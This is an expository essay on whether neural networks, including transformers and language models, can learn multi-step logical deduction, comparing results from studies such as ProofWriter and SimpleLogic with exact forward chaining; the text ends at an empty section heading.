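# Can neural networks learn multi-step logical deduction, and how do they compare with explicit logical reasoning?

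## What multi-step deduction is, and what it would mean for a network to learn it

Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. In multi-step deduction, the conclusion of one inference serves as a premise of the next, sometimes through dozens or hundreds of inferences. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trace the goal of building programs that do this to Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist of 1956 and John McCarthy's Advice Taker of 1959. In such programs, a person writes the rules of inference and the machine applies them exactly.

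A neural network's behaviour depends instead on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs agree with a collection of examples. Nobody writes rules of inference into it. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, and people rely on them for mathematics, programming and questions such as whether a case complies with a policy, where one wrong step can make the conclusion wrong. Researchers disagree about whether a network can learn multi-step deduction from examples, and about its advantages and disadvantages compared with a program that applies the rules exactly.

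### A small problem, solved forwards and backwards

Suppose the letters A to E stand for statements that may be true or false. The facts are A and B, and the rules are "A and B gives C", "C gives D", and "D and A gives E". The query is whether E follows from these facts and rules. A might mean "the applicant has signed", B "the fee has arrived", and C "the application is complete", but the methods below never use the meanings. Each rule is a Horn rule, which has one or more conditions joined by "and", a single conclusion, and no negation.

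Forward chaining starts from the facts and repeatedly applies every rule whose conditions are met, until it derives the query or nothing new follows.

| Round | Known at the start | Rule that applies | New conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A and B gives C | C |
| 2 | A, B, C | C gives D | D |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | D and A gives E | E |

Backward chaining starts from E. The only rule that concludes E requires D and A, so it replaces the goal E with D and A. D requires C, so the goals become C and A. C requires A and B, both of which are facts, so no goal remains and the answer is yes.

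Poole and Mackworth (2023) compare the two directions in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, which covers rules of this kind in the section *Propositional Definite Clauses*. Forward chaining derives everything that follows, including conclusions irrelevant to the query. Backward chaining considers only what the query might need, but when several rules conclude the same letter, it has to pick one and may have to come back and try another. It can also loop forever on a pair of rules such as "F gives G" and "G gives F", unless the program checks for loops.

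*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) defines proof depth as the round of forward chaining in which the query first appears. A fact has depth 0, and a conclusion is one deeper than its deepest premise. E rests on D (depth 2) and A (depth 0), so its proof has depth 3. Depth therefore counts only the steps that must be done in sequence, which may be far fewer than all the steps in the problem. Adding the rules "A gives F" and "B gives G" would produce two more conclusions in the first round without changing the depth of E.

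Deleting the fact B, a single letter in the text, changes the correct answer from yes to no. Forward chaining now derives nothing, because the first rule requires B, the second requires C and the third requires D. Backward chaining runs as before until it reaches the goal B, where it fails because no fact or rule establishes B.

Such pairs are useful for testing because a method that relies on a problem's general appearance will tend to give both members the same answer. A method could still tell them apart by counting facts (two in one version, one in the other), so Vompa and Tammet usually compensate for what they remove. In the small example, replacing B with an irrelevant fact F keeps the count at two facts and three rules, and E still does not follow. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) use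 the same idea on a much larger scale, making a query unprovable by altering one argument of one fact in a program that may run to tens of thousands of words.

### Why the exact procedure works at any depth

The right answer to the original problem is "yes" because the premises entail the conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every case in which they are all true. *Propositional Logic*, lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, gives the equivalent condition that there is no case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A case is an assignment of true or false to every letter, so five letters give 32 cases.

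With both facts in place, exactly one of the 32 cases makes all the premises true. Every letter is true in that case, including E, so the premises entail E. Without B as a premise, five cases satisfy the remaining premises, and E is true in four of them. In the fifth, A is true and B, C, D and E are false, so the premises no longer entail E. Somebody who answered "yes" because E holds in four of the five cases would be wrong.

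Without B, E might still be true, and for Poole and Mackworth a "no" means only that E does not follow from the premises. Clark and colleagues instead adopt a closed-world assumption, under which anything one cannot derive counts as false. The networks in their experiments therefore learn to answer "false" where a stricter reader would answer "does not follow".

Checking entailment by listing cases soon becomes impractical. A chain of 300 steps involves at least 301 letters, which give more than 10^90 cases. Forward chaining doesn't list them, and what justifies skipping them is that it is sound and complete. A procedure is sound if the premises entail everything it derives, and complete if it can derive everything they entail.

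Forward chaining on Horn rules is both sound and complete, and *Propositional Definite Clauses* gives short proofs of both properties. For soundness, suppose the procedure derived a letter that the premises do not entail, and take the first such letter. It came from a rule whose conditions were derived earlier, so the premises entail those conditions. Whenever the premises are true, the rule and its conditions are true, so the letter must be true as well. The premises therefore entail the letter, which contradicts the supposition.

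To prove completeness, we consider the case where every letter the procedure has derived by the time it stops is true and every other letter is false. Each rule is true in this case, because a rule with true conditions and a false conclusion would have applied and added its conclusion. The case therefore satisfies all the premises, so they don't entail any of the letters that are false in it, which are the ones the procedure failed to derive. In the example without B, this is the fifth case above, with A true and the rest false.

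Neither argument depends on how many rules there are or how deep the proof goes, so a correct program that handles depth 3 also handles depth 300, given time and memory. Each rule applies at most once, so with sensible bookkeeping the running time is proportional to the size of the problem. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked their test problems with an interpreter for Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules and which answers queries by backward chaining. Their deepest problems have depth 22 and a median length of 62,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the interpreter needed half a second for the largest.

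Horn rules are an easy case because a simple procedure can quickly work out what follows from them. Once premises may contain "or" and negation freely, deciding what follows is NP-complete, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem, and exact programs have to search. Much of the research on networks therefore stays with Horn rules, so that if a network fails, the reason isn't that the logic was too hard for any machine.

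### What a network does with the same text

When a language model is given the facts, the rules and the query as text, nothing in it obviously corresponds to the table of rounds above. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes the loop that produces the answer. The program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. Each layer of the network transforms the vectors by arithmetic with the weights, and the last layer outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

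The usual network for this work is the transformer, whose distinctive operation is attention. At each layer, attention updates each token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens' vectors, giving more weight to those that match it best. In the small example, attention could let the vector at the rule "A and B gives C" pick up the information that A and B are among the facts. Transformers stack 12 to 96 or more blocks, each with its own attention step, according to an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's book (2025). The designers fix the number of blocks when they build the model, so it is the same for a proof of depth 3 as for one of depth 300. Researchers disagree about how far this limits reasoning.

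A network's layers can carry out rounds of forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of BERT, a transformer from 2018, by hand so that each layer after the first performs one round. This doesn't show that training would find such weights, because training works from examples. Clark and colleagues generated small random sets of facts and rules, computed by exact forward chaining which statements followed, and translated them into simple English ("If someone is young and round then they are kind"). Their network, RoBERTa, gave each statement a single score, with anything above zero counting as "true". Training adjusted the weights so that the scores better matched the correct labels. The examples included no derivations, so whatever logic the network learned came from which texts were labeled "true" and which "false".

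A language model can answer such a problem directly or write out its reasoning first, and results for one method provide little evidence about the other. In direct answering, the model gives its answer with no intermediate text, so all the reasoning has to happen within one pass through the layers. In the other method, the model first writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, such as "A and B hold, so C. C gives D. D and A give E. The answer is yes." Each token of the trace requires another pass through the network, and later passes take the earlier conclusions as input. A problem of depth 3 becomes three problems of depth 1, and the amount of computation grows with the length of the trace. Developers now train models to produce such traces using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training strengthens whatever led to a correct final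 answer, and the resulting models are called reasoning models.

Writing a trace can make a very large difference to accuracy. Vompa and Tammet tested openly available models of about 30 billion parameters on two families of Horn problems up to depth 6. When the models answered directly, accuracy on one family fell to about 50 per cent from depth 2 onwards, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question. One of the models, Qwen 3, stayed above 90 per cent on both families when it could write a trace.

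A model can also use a solver, a program that decides logical problems by exact rules. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, divides this process into three stages. The model translates the text into symbols, the solver works out the symbolic answer, and a last step turns that answer back into ordinary language. The translation is the weak point. If the model omits the fact B, the solver will correctly report that E does not follow from what it received. LINC, one system the survey describes, therefore produces several translations and takes a majority vote. Using a solver is also not always worthwhile. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports gains on constraint problems, which require repeatedly trying combinations and backing out of dead ends.

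### What would count as having learned it

How much a high test score proves depends on where the test problems came from. Researchers commonly draw them from the same source as the training problems, with the same mix of sizes, depths and shapes. This source is called the training distribution. A high score on new problems from it is the lowest grade of success. It shows that the network has not merely memorised its examples, but not how the network gets its answers. In randomly generated problems, for instance, a query is generally more likely to be provable when there are more rules, so a network can do better than guessing by counting rules. Counting rules is a shortcut, meaning a feature or computation that predicts the answer without carrying out the inference.

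A network has learned deduction in a stronger sense if it has acquired a procedure that keeps working when the problems change. One way to test this is with problems that need deeper proofs than any in training, and success on them is called depth generalisation. Clark and colleagues trained separate networks on problems up to depth 0, 1, 2 and 3 and tested all of them up to depth 5. Vompa and Tammet trained to depth 6 and tested to depth 12. Gontier (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, found that transformers trained to write out proofs had trouble with sequences longer than those in their training.

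The other way is to keep the depth the same and generate the problems differently. Zhang and colleagues used two methods to generate problems from the same class. One picks facts and rules at random and then computes which letters are true; the other first decides at random which letters will be true and then picks facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce every problem in the class, but with different frequencies. The correct way of reasoning is the same for both, so they count a network as not having learned to reason if it does well on problems from one method and badly on problems from the other.

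That inference is persuasive when the new problems are no deeper than the old ones, but weaker when they are deeper. Al-Negheimish and colleagues write that a model with a robust implementation of the algorithm should "in principle" generalise beyond shallow depths. The qualification matters because a network could have learned forward chaining correctly and still run out of layers, or out of room for its trace. Similarly, success at depth 12 is encouraging evidence that a network will succeed at depth 13, but weak evidence that it will succeed at depth 300.

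The highest grade is a guarantee for every problem, which forward chaining has because it is sound and complete. Tests cannot establish this guarantee because there are always problems outside the test. It requires a proof about the procedure itself, like the two above. Zhang and colleagues could give one for the BERT whose weights they set by hand, up to the depth its layers allow, but training a network does not produce such a proof for the weights it learns.

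Three views have developed around these grades. The first, which goes back to experiments by Clark and colleagues, is that networks can learn inference well enough to apply it beyond the problems they trained on. The second, with Zhang and colleagues as an early source, is that networks mostly learn features that correlate with the right answer. The third is that networks should propose steps, translations or whole proofs, and an exact program should decide whether to accept them. The views differ on whether a fixed number of layers limits the depth of reasoning, whether training finds a procedure that still works on longer proofs, and how deep current models' valid derivations go. They also differ on whether small errors accumulate over a chain of steps, and how much a high probability of being right is worth when an exact method could offer certainty.

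## The view that networks can learn to infer

On this view, deduction is a computation that a network can learn from examples. Clark and colleagues group it with machine translation and symbolic integration, which transformers had already learned. If the examples are varied enough, what the network learns should also work on problems unlike them. An objection much older than transformers is that networks lack the internal structure that logic needs.

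### An objection from 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) criticised connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind in terms of neural networks. They argued from a regularity in human thought they called systematicity. Somebody who can infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer "Mary went to the store". A classical model, which computes by operating on symbols, explains why the two abilities come together, because its rule for taking apart sentences joined by "and" works on the form of the sentence, whoever the people in it are. A network might have one ability and lack the other, depending on its connections and training.

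Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can learn and can realise virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs, so a network that only gave right answers would not have refuted them. They also allowed that a network could be the hardware on which a symbol system runs. In that case, a network that reasoned well would do so because it ran a symbol system, and the classical theory would still explain its reasoning.

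Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes how some connectionists, including Paul Smolensky, responded to the challenge by trying to give networks structured representations that were not classical. This is difficult even for a rule as short as "C gives D". Suppose a network represents C by the vector (1, 2) and D by (3, 1), and represents the rule by adding the two. The sum is (4, 3), which is also the sum for "D gives C", so it doesn't show which letter is the condition.

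*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1990) defined a way to keep that information. The elements of a structure are its fillers, here C and D, and the positions they occupy are its roles, here "condition" and "conclusion". Fillers and roles both have vectors. To bind a filler to its role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products called their tensor product. The sum of the grids represents the whole rule.

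Let (1, 0) stand for "condition" and (0, 1) for "conclusion". C as the condition gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and D as the conclusion gives one with rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Their sum has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), with C in the first column and D in the second. "D gives C" swaps the columns, so the two rules now have different representations.

The letters are easy to spot only because these role vectors are so simple. With (1, 1) for "condition" and (1, −1) for "conclusion", the rule "C gives D" becomes a grid with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), where neither column matches C or D. Averaging the two columns gives C, (1, 2), and half the difference between them gives D, (3, 1). A network can therefore store a structured expression in numbers that look like noise and recover it with simple arithmetic. This does not show that training would lead a network to store expressions this way,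 and for a long time the evidence for learned inference came only from how networks behaved.

### Learning from rules written in English

The best-known early evidence for this view comes from experiments by Clark and colleagues. Each problem had 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. Each dataset had 100,000 questions, and no set of facts and rules appeared in both training and test. Networks answered over 99 per cent of questions correctly when tested on the same range of depths they had trained on. The experiments also tested networks on deeper problems than those in their training.

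| Deepest problems in training | Accuracy at depth 3 | Accuracy at depth 4 | Accuracy at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

A network trained to depth 3 lost only about one percentage point at depth 5. Proponents take this to mean that, given deep enough examples, a network learns something closer to the procedure itself than to answers suited to particular depths. In the same table, a network trained only to depth 2 scored 37.2 per cent at depth 5, so the result depends heavily on the training examples. (Scores can fall below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because most of the deep questions had the answer "true", and a network trained only on stated facts learned to call everything else "false".) Depth 5 is also only two levels beyond the depth-3 network's training.

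Clark and colleagues also tested whether the network's answers depended on the right premises. They took 5,904 provable statements from problems without negation and removed the sentences of each problem one at a time. When the missing sentence was irrelevant to the proof, the network correctly kept answering "true" more than 99 per cent of the time. When every proof needed the missing sentence, the network correctly changed its answer to "false" in 81 per cent of cases, but in the rest it still answered "true", although the statement could no longer be proved. An exact program would have changed its answer every time, a difference that was not apparent from the network's score of 99.4 per cent on the unaltered problems.

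Clark and colleagues also tested the networks on two sets of hand-written rules whose vocabulary was almost entirely new to them. One was a well-known logic puzzle about which birds can fly, and the other described an electrical circuit. The network trained to the greatest depth scored above 90 per cent on five of the six versions. On the sixth, a circuit with 12 rules, it scored 76.7 per cent, while a network trained only to depth 1 scored 97.5 per cent. Nearly all the failures involved a form of question that the researchers' generator had rarely produced, and they warn that even varied training can leave unexpected blind spots. They conclude that transformers can reproduce the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, but leave open whether this amounts to reasoning.

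### One step at a time

A network that answers only "true" or "false" gives its users no derivation to inspect. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) trained a larger transformer, T5 with 11 billion parameters, to write proofs, and compared two methods. In the all-at-once version, the network reads the facts, rules and query, then writes the answer and the whole proof together. In the iterative version, the network writes one new conclusion and the facts and rule it follows from. An ordinary program adds the conclusion to the text and runs the network again, until the network writes "None". Given the facts A and B and the three rules of the small example, the iterative version would write C on the first run, D on the second and E on the third.

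Both versions trained on problems up to depth 3. A proof counted as correct only if it matched a valid proof exactly.

| Proof depth | Correct proofs, all at once | Correct proofs, iterative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 87.8% |

The all-at-once version was slightly more accurate at the depth it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply at greater depths. The iterative version's accuracy barely declined, because its network only has to do one step at a time, like a model that writes a reasoning trace. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that errors accumulate across iterations, but single steps were reliable enough to keep the total error small at these depths.

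The network is responsible for only part of this success. It read the sentences, found a rule whose conditions the facts met, and wrote down what followed, but a person wrote the loop that takes the system past its training depth. Supporters of this view can reply that people also do long proofs one line at a time, and that today's reasoning models run the loop themselves by writing each conclusion into their traces. That seems right, but it narrows the claim. The experiment supports the idea that a network can learn to apply a rule reliably, but it does not show whether a network can learn to carry out a long deduction in one pass.

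Tafjord and colleagues also checked the all-at-once proofs by giving each step of a finished proof back to the same network as a separate question. The network's answers did not always match the proof. At depth 5, 27.4 per cent of the proofs were correct, but only 13.8 per cent were both correct and consistent with these answers. An iterative proof cannot have this inconsistency, because it consists of steps the network actually took. However, the iterative version does the wasted work of forward chaining, and each conclusion it adds uses up some of the 512 tokens that the network takes as input by default.

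### What networks offer beside exact programs

Another argument for networks is that they can start from ordinary prose, whereas a solver depends on a correct translation of the premises into symbols. Clark and colleagues asked crowdworkers to reword their facts and rules, which produced sentences such as "Alan is on the young side, but rough." Networks without training on such wording scored at most 66.6 per cent. A network trained on both the original and the reworded text scored 98.8 per cent on new rewordings. In another experiment, the researchers consistently replaced every word with a random one and trained a network on the result. It scored 83.3 per cent, against 99.3 per cent in normal English. Because the swap preserves the logic, the difference shows how much the network's learning relied on its earlier exposure to English.

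Ordinary arguments also leave premises out. Tafjord and colleagues trained a network to take a statement that did not follow from the premises and name every fact that, added on its own, would make it follow. It gave exactly the right set 94.5 per cent of the time, though only 62 per cent on one of the hand-written circuits. To produce the correct answers for training, they had a theorem prover try every possible fact, which is practical only with a tiny vocabulary. The hope is that a network can make a good guess when there are too many facts to try. It may also be able to fill the gap from what it already knows. Tafjord and colleagues discuss earlier work by Talmor and colleagues, who retrained similar networks to combine stated rules with knowledge from their earlier training on text.

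False premises are another difficulty, since an exact program will derive everything that follows from them. Much of the work on tolerating such noise concerns knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "Turin, is a, city" and come with rules for deriving more. For example, if every city is a place, then Turin is a place. *Deep Learning for Ontology Reasoning* (2017) reported that a network could "easily compete with, or even outperform" logic-based programs at this kind of task. When the premises are clean and complete, a network can outperform a sound and complete program only in speed, so any other advantage has to come from premises that are noisy or incomplete. *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023), a survey, describes a network that Makni and Hendler designed to tolerate noise, but notes that they did not consider large and noisy data.

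The same survey covers work by Ebrahimi, Hitzler and colleagues on "deep deductive reasoners". Their network stored the triples in a memory and read from it several times before answering. They also renamed the symbols consistently across all their knowledge graphs, which let the network reason over graphs it had never seen, without retraining. Names have no bearing on which conclusions follow, and a network that is never given the original names cannot learn to rely on them. This goes some way towards the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, though the researchers achieved it by preparing the data.

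Networks may also be good at choosing which step to take. After training to depth 5, ProofWriter's all-at-once network wrote a correct proof for 89.3 per cent of the problems at that depth. These problems have about ten derivable conclusions on average, and the network selected the ones the query needed without first deriving the rest. An exact program can easily derive all of them, so this skill matters more in mathematics, where there are far too many possible steps to try and where AI systems have found proofs that a proof assistant then checked.

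### Symbols inside a language model

Because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that networks could produce the right outputs, these results don't settle the dispute with them. Settling it requires examining the vectors inside the networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, did this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They quote Smolensky's 1990 remark that learning methods did not yet seem powerful enough for networks to learn representations of language. They hypothesize that ordinary networks now develop tensor product representations through training, without anyone designing them in.

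Their method, DISCOVER, begins with a guess by the researchers about which roles a network uses. They then fit an equation to the network's vectors:

representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector of a filler, each r is the vector of its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication that turned C and "condition" into a grid. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum to match the size and orientation of the network's own vectors. Training adjusts all these quantities to bring the equation's output as close as possible to what the network produces. The researchers then replace the network's vectors with the equation's and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

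The equation can only express a narrow range of functions, so it may well fail. In small networks that reverse a list of letters, it worked almost perfectly when the roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list, but badly when the roles recorded only which letters were present.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on logic problems. Each problem gave two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", followed by four candidate conclusions. The model had to return the first candidate that follows from the premises (here, "No gamblers are polite agents"). The prompt took the model straight to its final answer (direct answering). It was right 76 per cent of the time, its lowest score on the study's six tasks, which also covered arithmetic, computer code and rewriting sentences.

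The researchers then replaced the model's vectors for the text of the problem, at all 25 layers, with vectors from the equation. The roles that worked best described a word's place in the syllogism, for instance "the quantifier in the third candidate conclusion". Each token's vector also had to encode all the tokens before it, in roles of their own. After this replacement, the model answered correctly almost as often as before, with a gap of at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the six tasks. Roles based only on word order did worse on the syllogisms, although there were more of them (1,956 against 1,772), so the syllogism-based roles don't fit better merely because they have more numbers to adjust.

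The equation might fit the vectors well without describing what the model uses to produce its answers, so McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors to see whether the answers would change accordingly. For the expression −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the equation's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position". The answer should change from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. In computer code, they could move a letter from one list to another and get the output that the altered program would have produced. Across the six tasks, they tried 31 kinds of edit, with an average success rate of 90.3 per cent. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it shows that the model's behaviour depends on the parts that the equation identifies.

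They also fitted the equation with certain pairings of word and position left out, then tested it on those pairings. For syllogisms of a fixed form with two such pairings, 94 per cent of the answers in the validation tests were right, whereas guessing which word went where would average at most 50 per cent. The model must therefore combine words and positions in a regular way, since otherwise the equation would have had no basis for predicting the omitted pairings.

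This is an impressive answer to the doubt about structure. But McCoy and colleagues favour a position that Smolensky calls limitivism, on which networks approach classical symbol systems without ever quite becoming them. In an experiment that illustrates this position, they trained a second network to reconstruct a complex sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. It succeeded 71 per cent of the time with the model's real vectors and 96 per cent with the equation's versions of them. The most likely explanation is that the real vectors hold a blurred copy of the structure, which the equation sharpens.

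### From encoding a problem to solving it

A model with symbols inside it does not necessarily reason as reliably as a program that manipulates symbols. GPT-OSS encoded the premises of the syllogisms in a structured form but still got about a quarter of the problems wrong. None of them required a chain of conclusions, and a short program would have got them all right.

One reason for the gap is that the equation describes how the model stores a problem. Another process has to turn the stored premises into a conclusion, and that process could be sound, a rough heuristic, or a mixture that varies from case to case. McCoy and colleagues leave to future research how networks build these representations and how later parts of the computation use them. The edits show that the process responds to the right parts of the problem, but a rough heuristic might do that too.

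The researchers hid certain pairings of words and positions from their equation, but not from GPT-OSS, which had already been trained. Networks that have not met a pairing in training often handle it badly. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks that had met "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues, who cite the study, tentatively suggest that a network may develop structured representations only for the combinations it has met. They compare this to a table of word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". If "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. A deep proof is also a new combination of familiar steps, so a network may fail to complete it even if its representations of the premises are regular.

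What a network encodes also depends on what its training rewards. When McCoy and colleagues trained small networks to put letters into alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant, an equation that ignored the letters' positions fitted the networks reasonably well. The same equation had failed on every network that had to copy, reverse or interleave its letters, which suggests that the networks encoded structure when the task required it. By the same reasoning, if the problems in a training set can be answered without following the rules from premise to conclusion, training on them does little to make a network learn to follow those rules.

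## The view that networks learn what correlates with the answer

On this view, networks trained on logic problems mostly learn shortcuts, because shortcuts are easier to learn than a chain of inferences. Zhang and colleagues made the best-known argument for it in 2022, partly in response to claims that networks like those of Clark and colleagues had learned to reason.

### Problems that a network could solve perfectly

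Zhang and colleagues built SimpleLogic, a collection of problems meant to be so simple that only the logic could cause a failure. Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, which correspond to the letters A to E in the small example. The facts have the form "Alice is tender", and the rules are Horn rules with one to three conditions, such as "If proud, then quaint". Each problem has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and the proof depth ranges from 0 to 6. All the sentences follow one template, and the meanings of the adjectives don't help in solving the problems.

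The BERT with hand-set weights can solve all of these problems. Its first layer turns each rule into a list of numbers with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for its adjective and a number for whether the network has established that adjective yet. A rule with fewer than three conditions gets dummy conditions that are always true.

In each later layer, attention compares the code in every condition slot with the codes in all the conclusion slots. A condition that matches an established conclusion receives a value between 0.8 and 1, and any other condition receives at most 0.2. The layer then adds the three values. The sum is at least 2.4 if all three conditions hold, and at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 if any of them fails. A simple calculation turns sums of 2.4 or more into "true" and sums below 2.3 into "false", so each layer carries out exactly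 one round of forward chaining.

With 12 layers, this network solves every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10, and Zhang and colleagues ran it and confirmed that it makes no mistakes. So when a trained BERT fails on problems of depth 6, it fails because training didn't find weights that solve them, not because the model lacks capacity.

### Near-perfect on one set and near chance on another

Sampling SimpleLogic problems uniformly would be useless, because over 99.99 per cent of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues instead compared their two methods of generating problems. Rule-priority picks the facts and rules first, while label-priority first decides which adjectives will be true. Label-priority arranges the adjectives in layers and links each one to adjectives with the same label (true or false) in the previous layer. It then adds random rules, leaving out any that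 would derive a false adjective from true ones.

They generated 560,000 problems with each method and trained a separate BERT on each set.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
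| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Networks often fail on data unlike their training data, and such failures are usually weak evidence about what they have learned, because the new data may contain something they have never seen. For example, a network that has only seen photographs of dogs by day may not recognise one at night. In SimpleLogic, either method can produce every problem, and only how often each problem appears differs. Forward chaining takes no account of these frequencies, so a network that had learned it would do equally well on both sets. A shortage of layers can't explain the failure either, since the network that scored 53.0 per cent at depth 2 on rule-priority problems scored 99.0 per cent at depth 6 on the kind of problems it was trained on.

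Although the method can produce every problem, the 560,000 training problems are a tiny sample, and few of them may look like the other method's typical output. That reasonably explains why training went wrong, but it doesn't support the claim that the network had learned the procedure.

But the two networks failed differently. The one trained on rule-priority problems scored 96 per cent or higher on label-priority problems up to depth 3, and collapsed only at greater depths. These scores would also fit a network that does a few rounds of inference roughly correctly and relies on correlations after that. Zhang and colleagues judge it more harshly, pointing out that it never reached 100 per cent even on the kind of problems it was trained on.

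A network trained on both sets together did well on both. The researchers then changed the label-priority method slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs. At depth 6, the network's accuracy dropped from 95.6 per cent on the mixture to 55.2 per cent on the altered problems.

### How a count comes to predict the answer

A small example shows where the misleading features come from. It has three letters, with A as the only fact and C as the query. There are six possible rules with a single condition, such as "A gives B" or "C gives A". C follows if the problem includes "A gives C", or if it includes both "A gives B" and "B gives C". The table covers every way of choosing one to five of the six rules.

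| Number of rules | Possible problems | Problems where C follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, someone who answers "yes" when there are three or more rules and "no" otherwise will be right 79 per cent of the time without reading the rules.

The same thing happens in SimpleLogic. The query is provable in 49.9 per cent of rule-priority problems with 38 rules and in 92.7 per cent of those with 80. This happens because adding a Horn rule can make new conclusions provable but never removes any, so provable queries will be more common among problems with more rules unless the dataset is built to prevent it. How strongly the number of rules predicts the answer depends on how the problems were generated, so a guess that works on one method's problems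 can mislead on the other's.

To find out whether BERT used this count, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-priority set in which half the problems were provable at each number of rules up to 80. The original network's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5 per cent to 88.3 per cent on this balanced set. A network trained on the balanced set scored 94.4 per cent there, so the problems weren't much harder, and the original network must have relied partly on the count. The network trained on the balanced set also did better on label-priority problems, scoring 68.1 per cent at depth 6 compared with the original's 57.3 per cent. This is still poor, and other features probably account for much of the remaining error.

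### Why the features are hard to remove

Balancing discards most of the data. Of 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only 339 can stay if half of the remaining problems must be unprovable. Zhang and colleagues had to generate 5.6 million problems to get a balanced set of the original size, and estimated that they would need about 56 million to extend the balance to 110 rules.

The number of rules is also only one of many features that help predict whether a query is provable. More facts make a query more likely to be provable, and longer rules make it less likely, because they have more conditions to meet. Combinations of features predict better than single ones. Rule-priority problems with 15 facts are provable 90.8 per cent of the time. The share rises to 97.5 per cent if they also average about 2.7 adjectives per premise, and to 99.1 per cent if they have exactly 58 rules as well. At 97.5 per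 cent, only 25 problems in 1,000 are unprovable, so a set with equal numbers of provable and unprovable problems can keep only 50, and one must generate 20 times as many problems as are needed. At 99.1 per cent, the factor is about 56. Some features may be too complicated for anybody to think of, so nobody could balance the data for them.

This is a good argument that removing problems from a random dataset can't clean it, but it doesn't prove that a network has to use the features that remain. Forward chaining gets every training problem right and no count does, so training always pushes the network somewhat toward doing better than counting. That push may be weak when easily computed features already give the right answer nearly every time. Researchers can also generate problems in matched pairs, which removes the correlation between the obvious counts and the answer without any filtering.

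Even when the numbers of facts and rules don't reveal the answer, a network may find another way to answer without following the deductive procedure. Pirozelli and Cozman (2025), in *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, trained small transformers from scratch on chains of rules such as "c gives f" and "f gives q", with the same number of facts and rules in every problem. The task was to distinguish chains that allowed two steps from chains that broke off after one, and nearly all the networks with more than one layer reached 99 per cent accuracy. On a three-step version, they learned the training problems almost perfectly but failed on new ones.

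Pirozelli and Cozman suspect that the networks memorised which rules fit together instead of following the chain. They estimate that memorising 422,500 combinations is enough for two steps, but that three steps would require more than 274 million. Their evidence for this mechanism is thin, since it relies on the attention patterns of two networks that were unusually easy to interpret. The failure at three steps is also hard to reconcile with the results of Clark and colleagues, whose networks managed five, although those networks had already been trained on a lot of English text.

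### Fragments of earlier solutions

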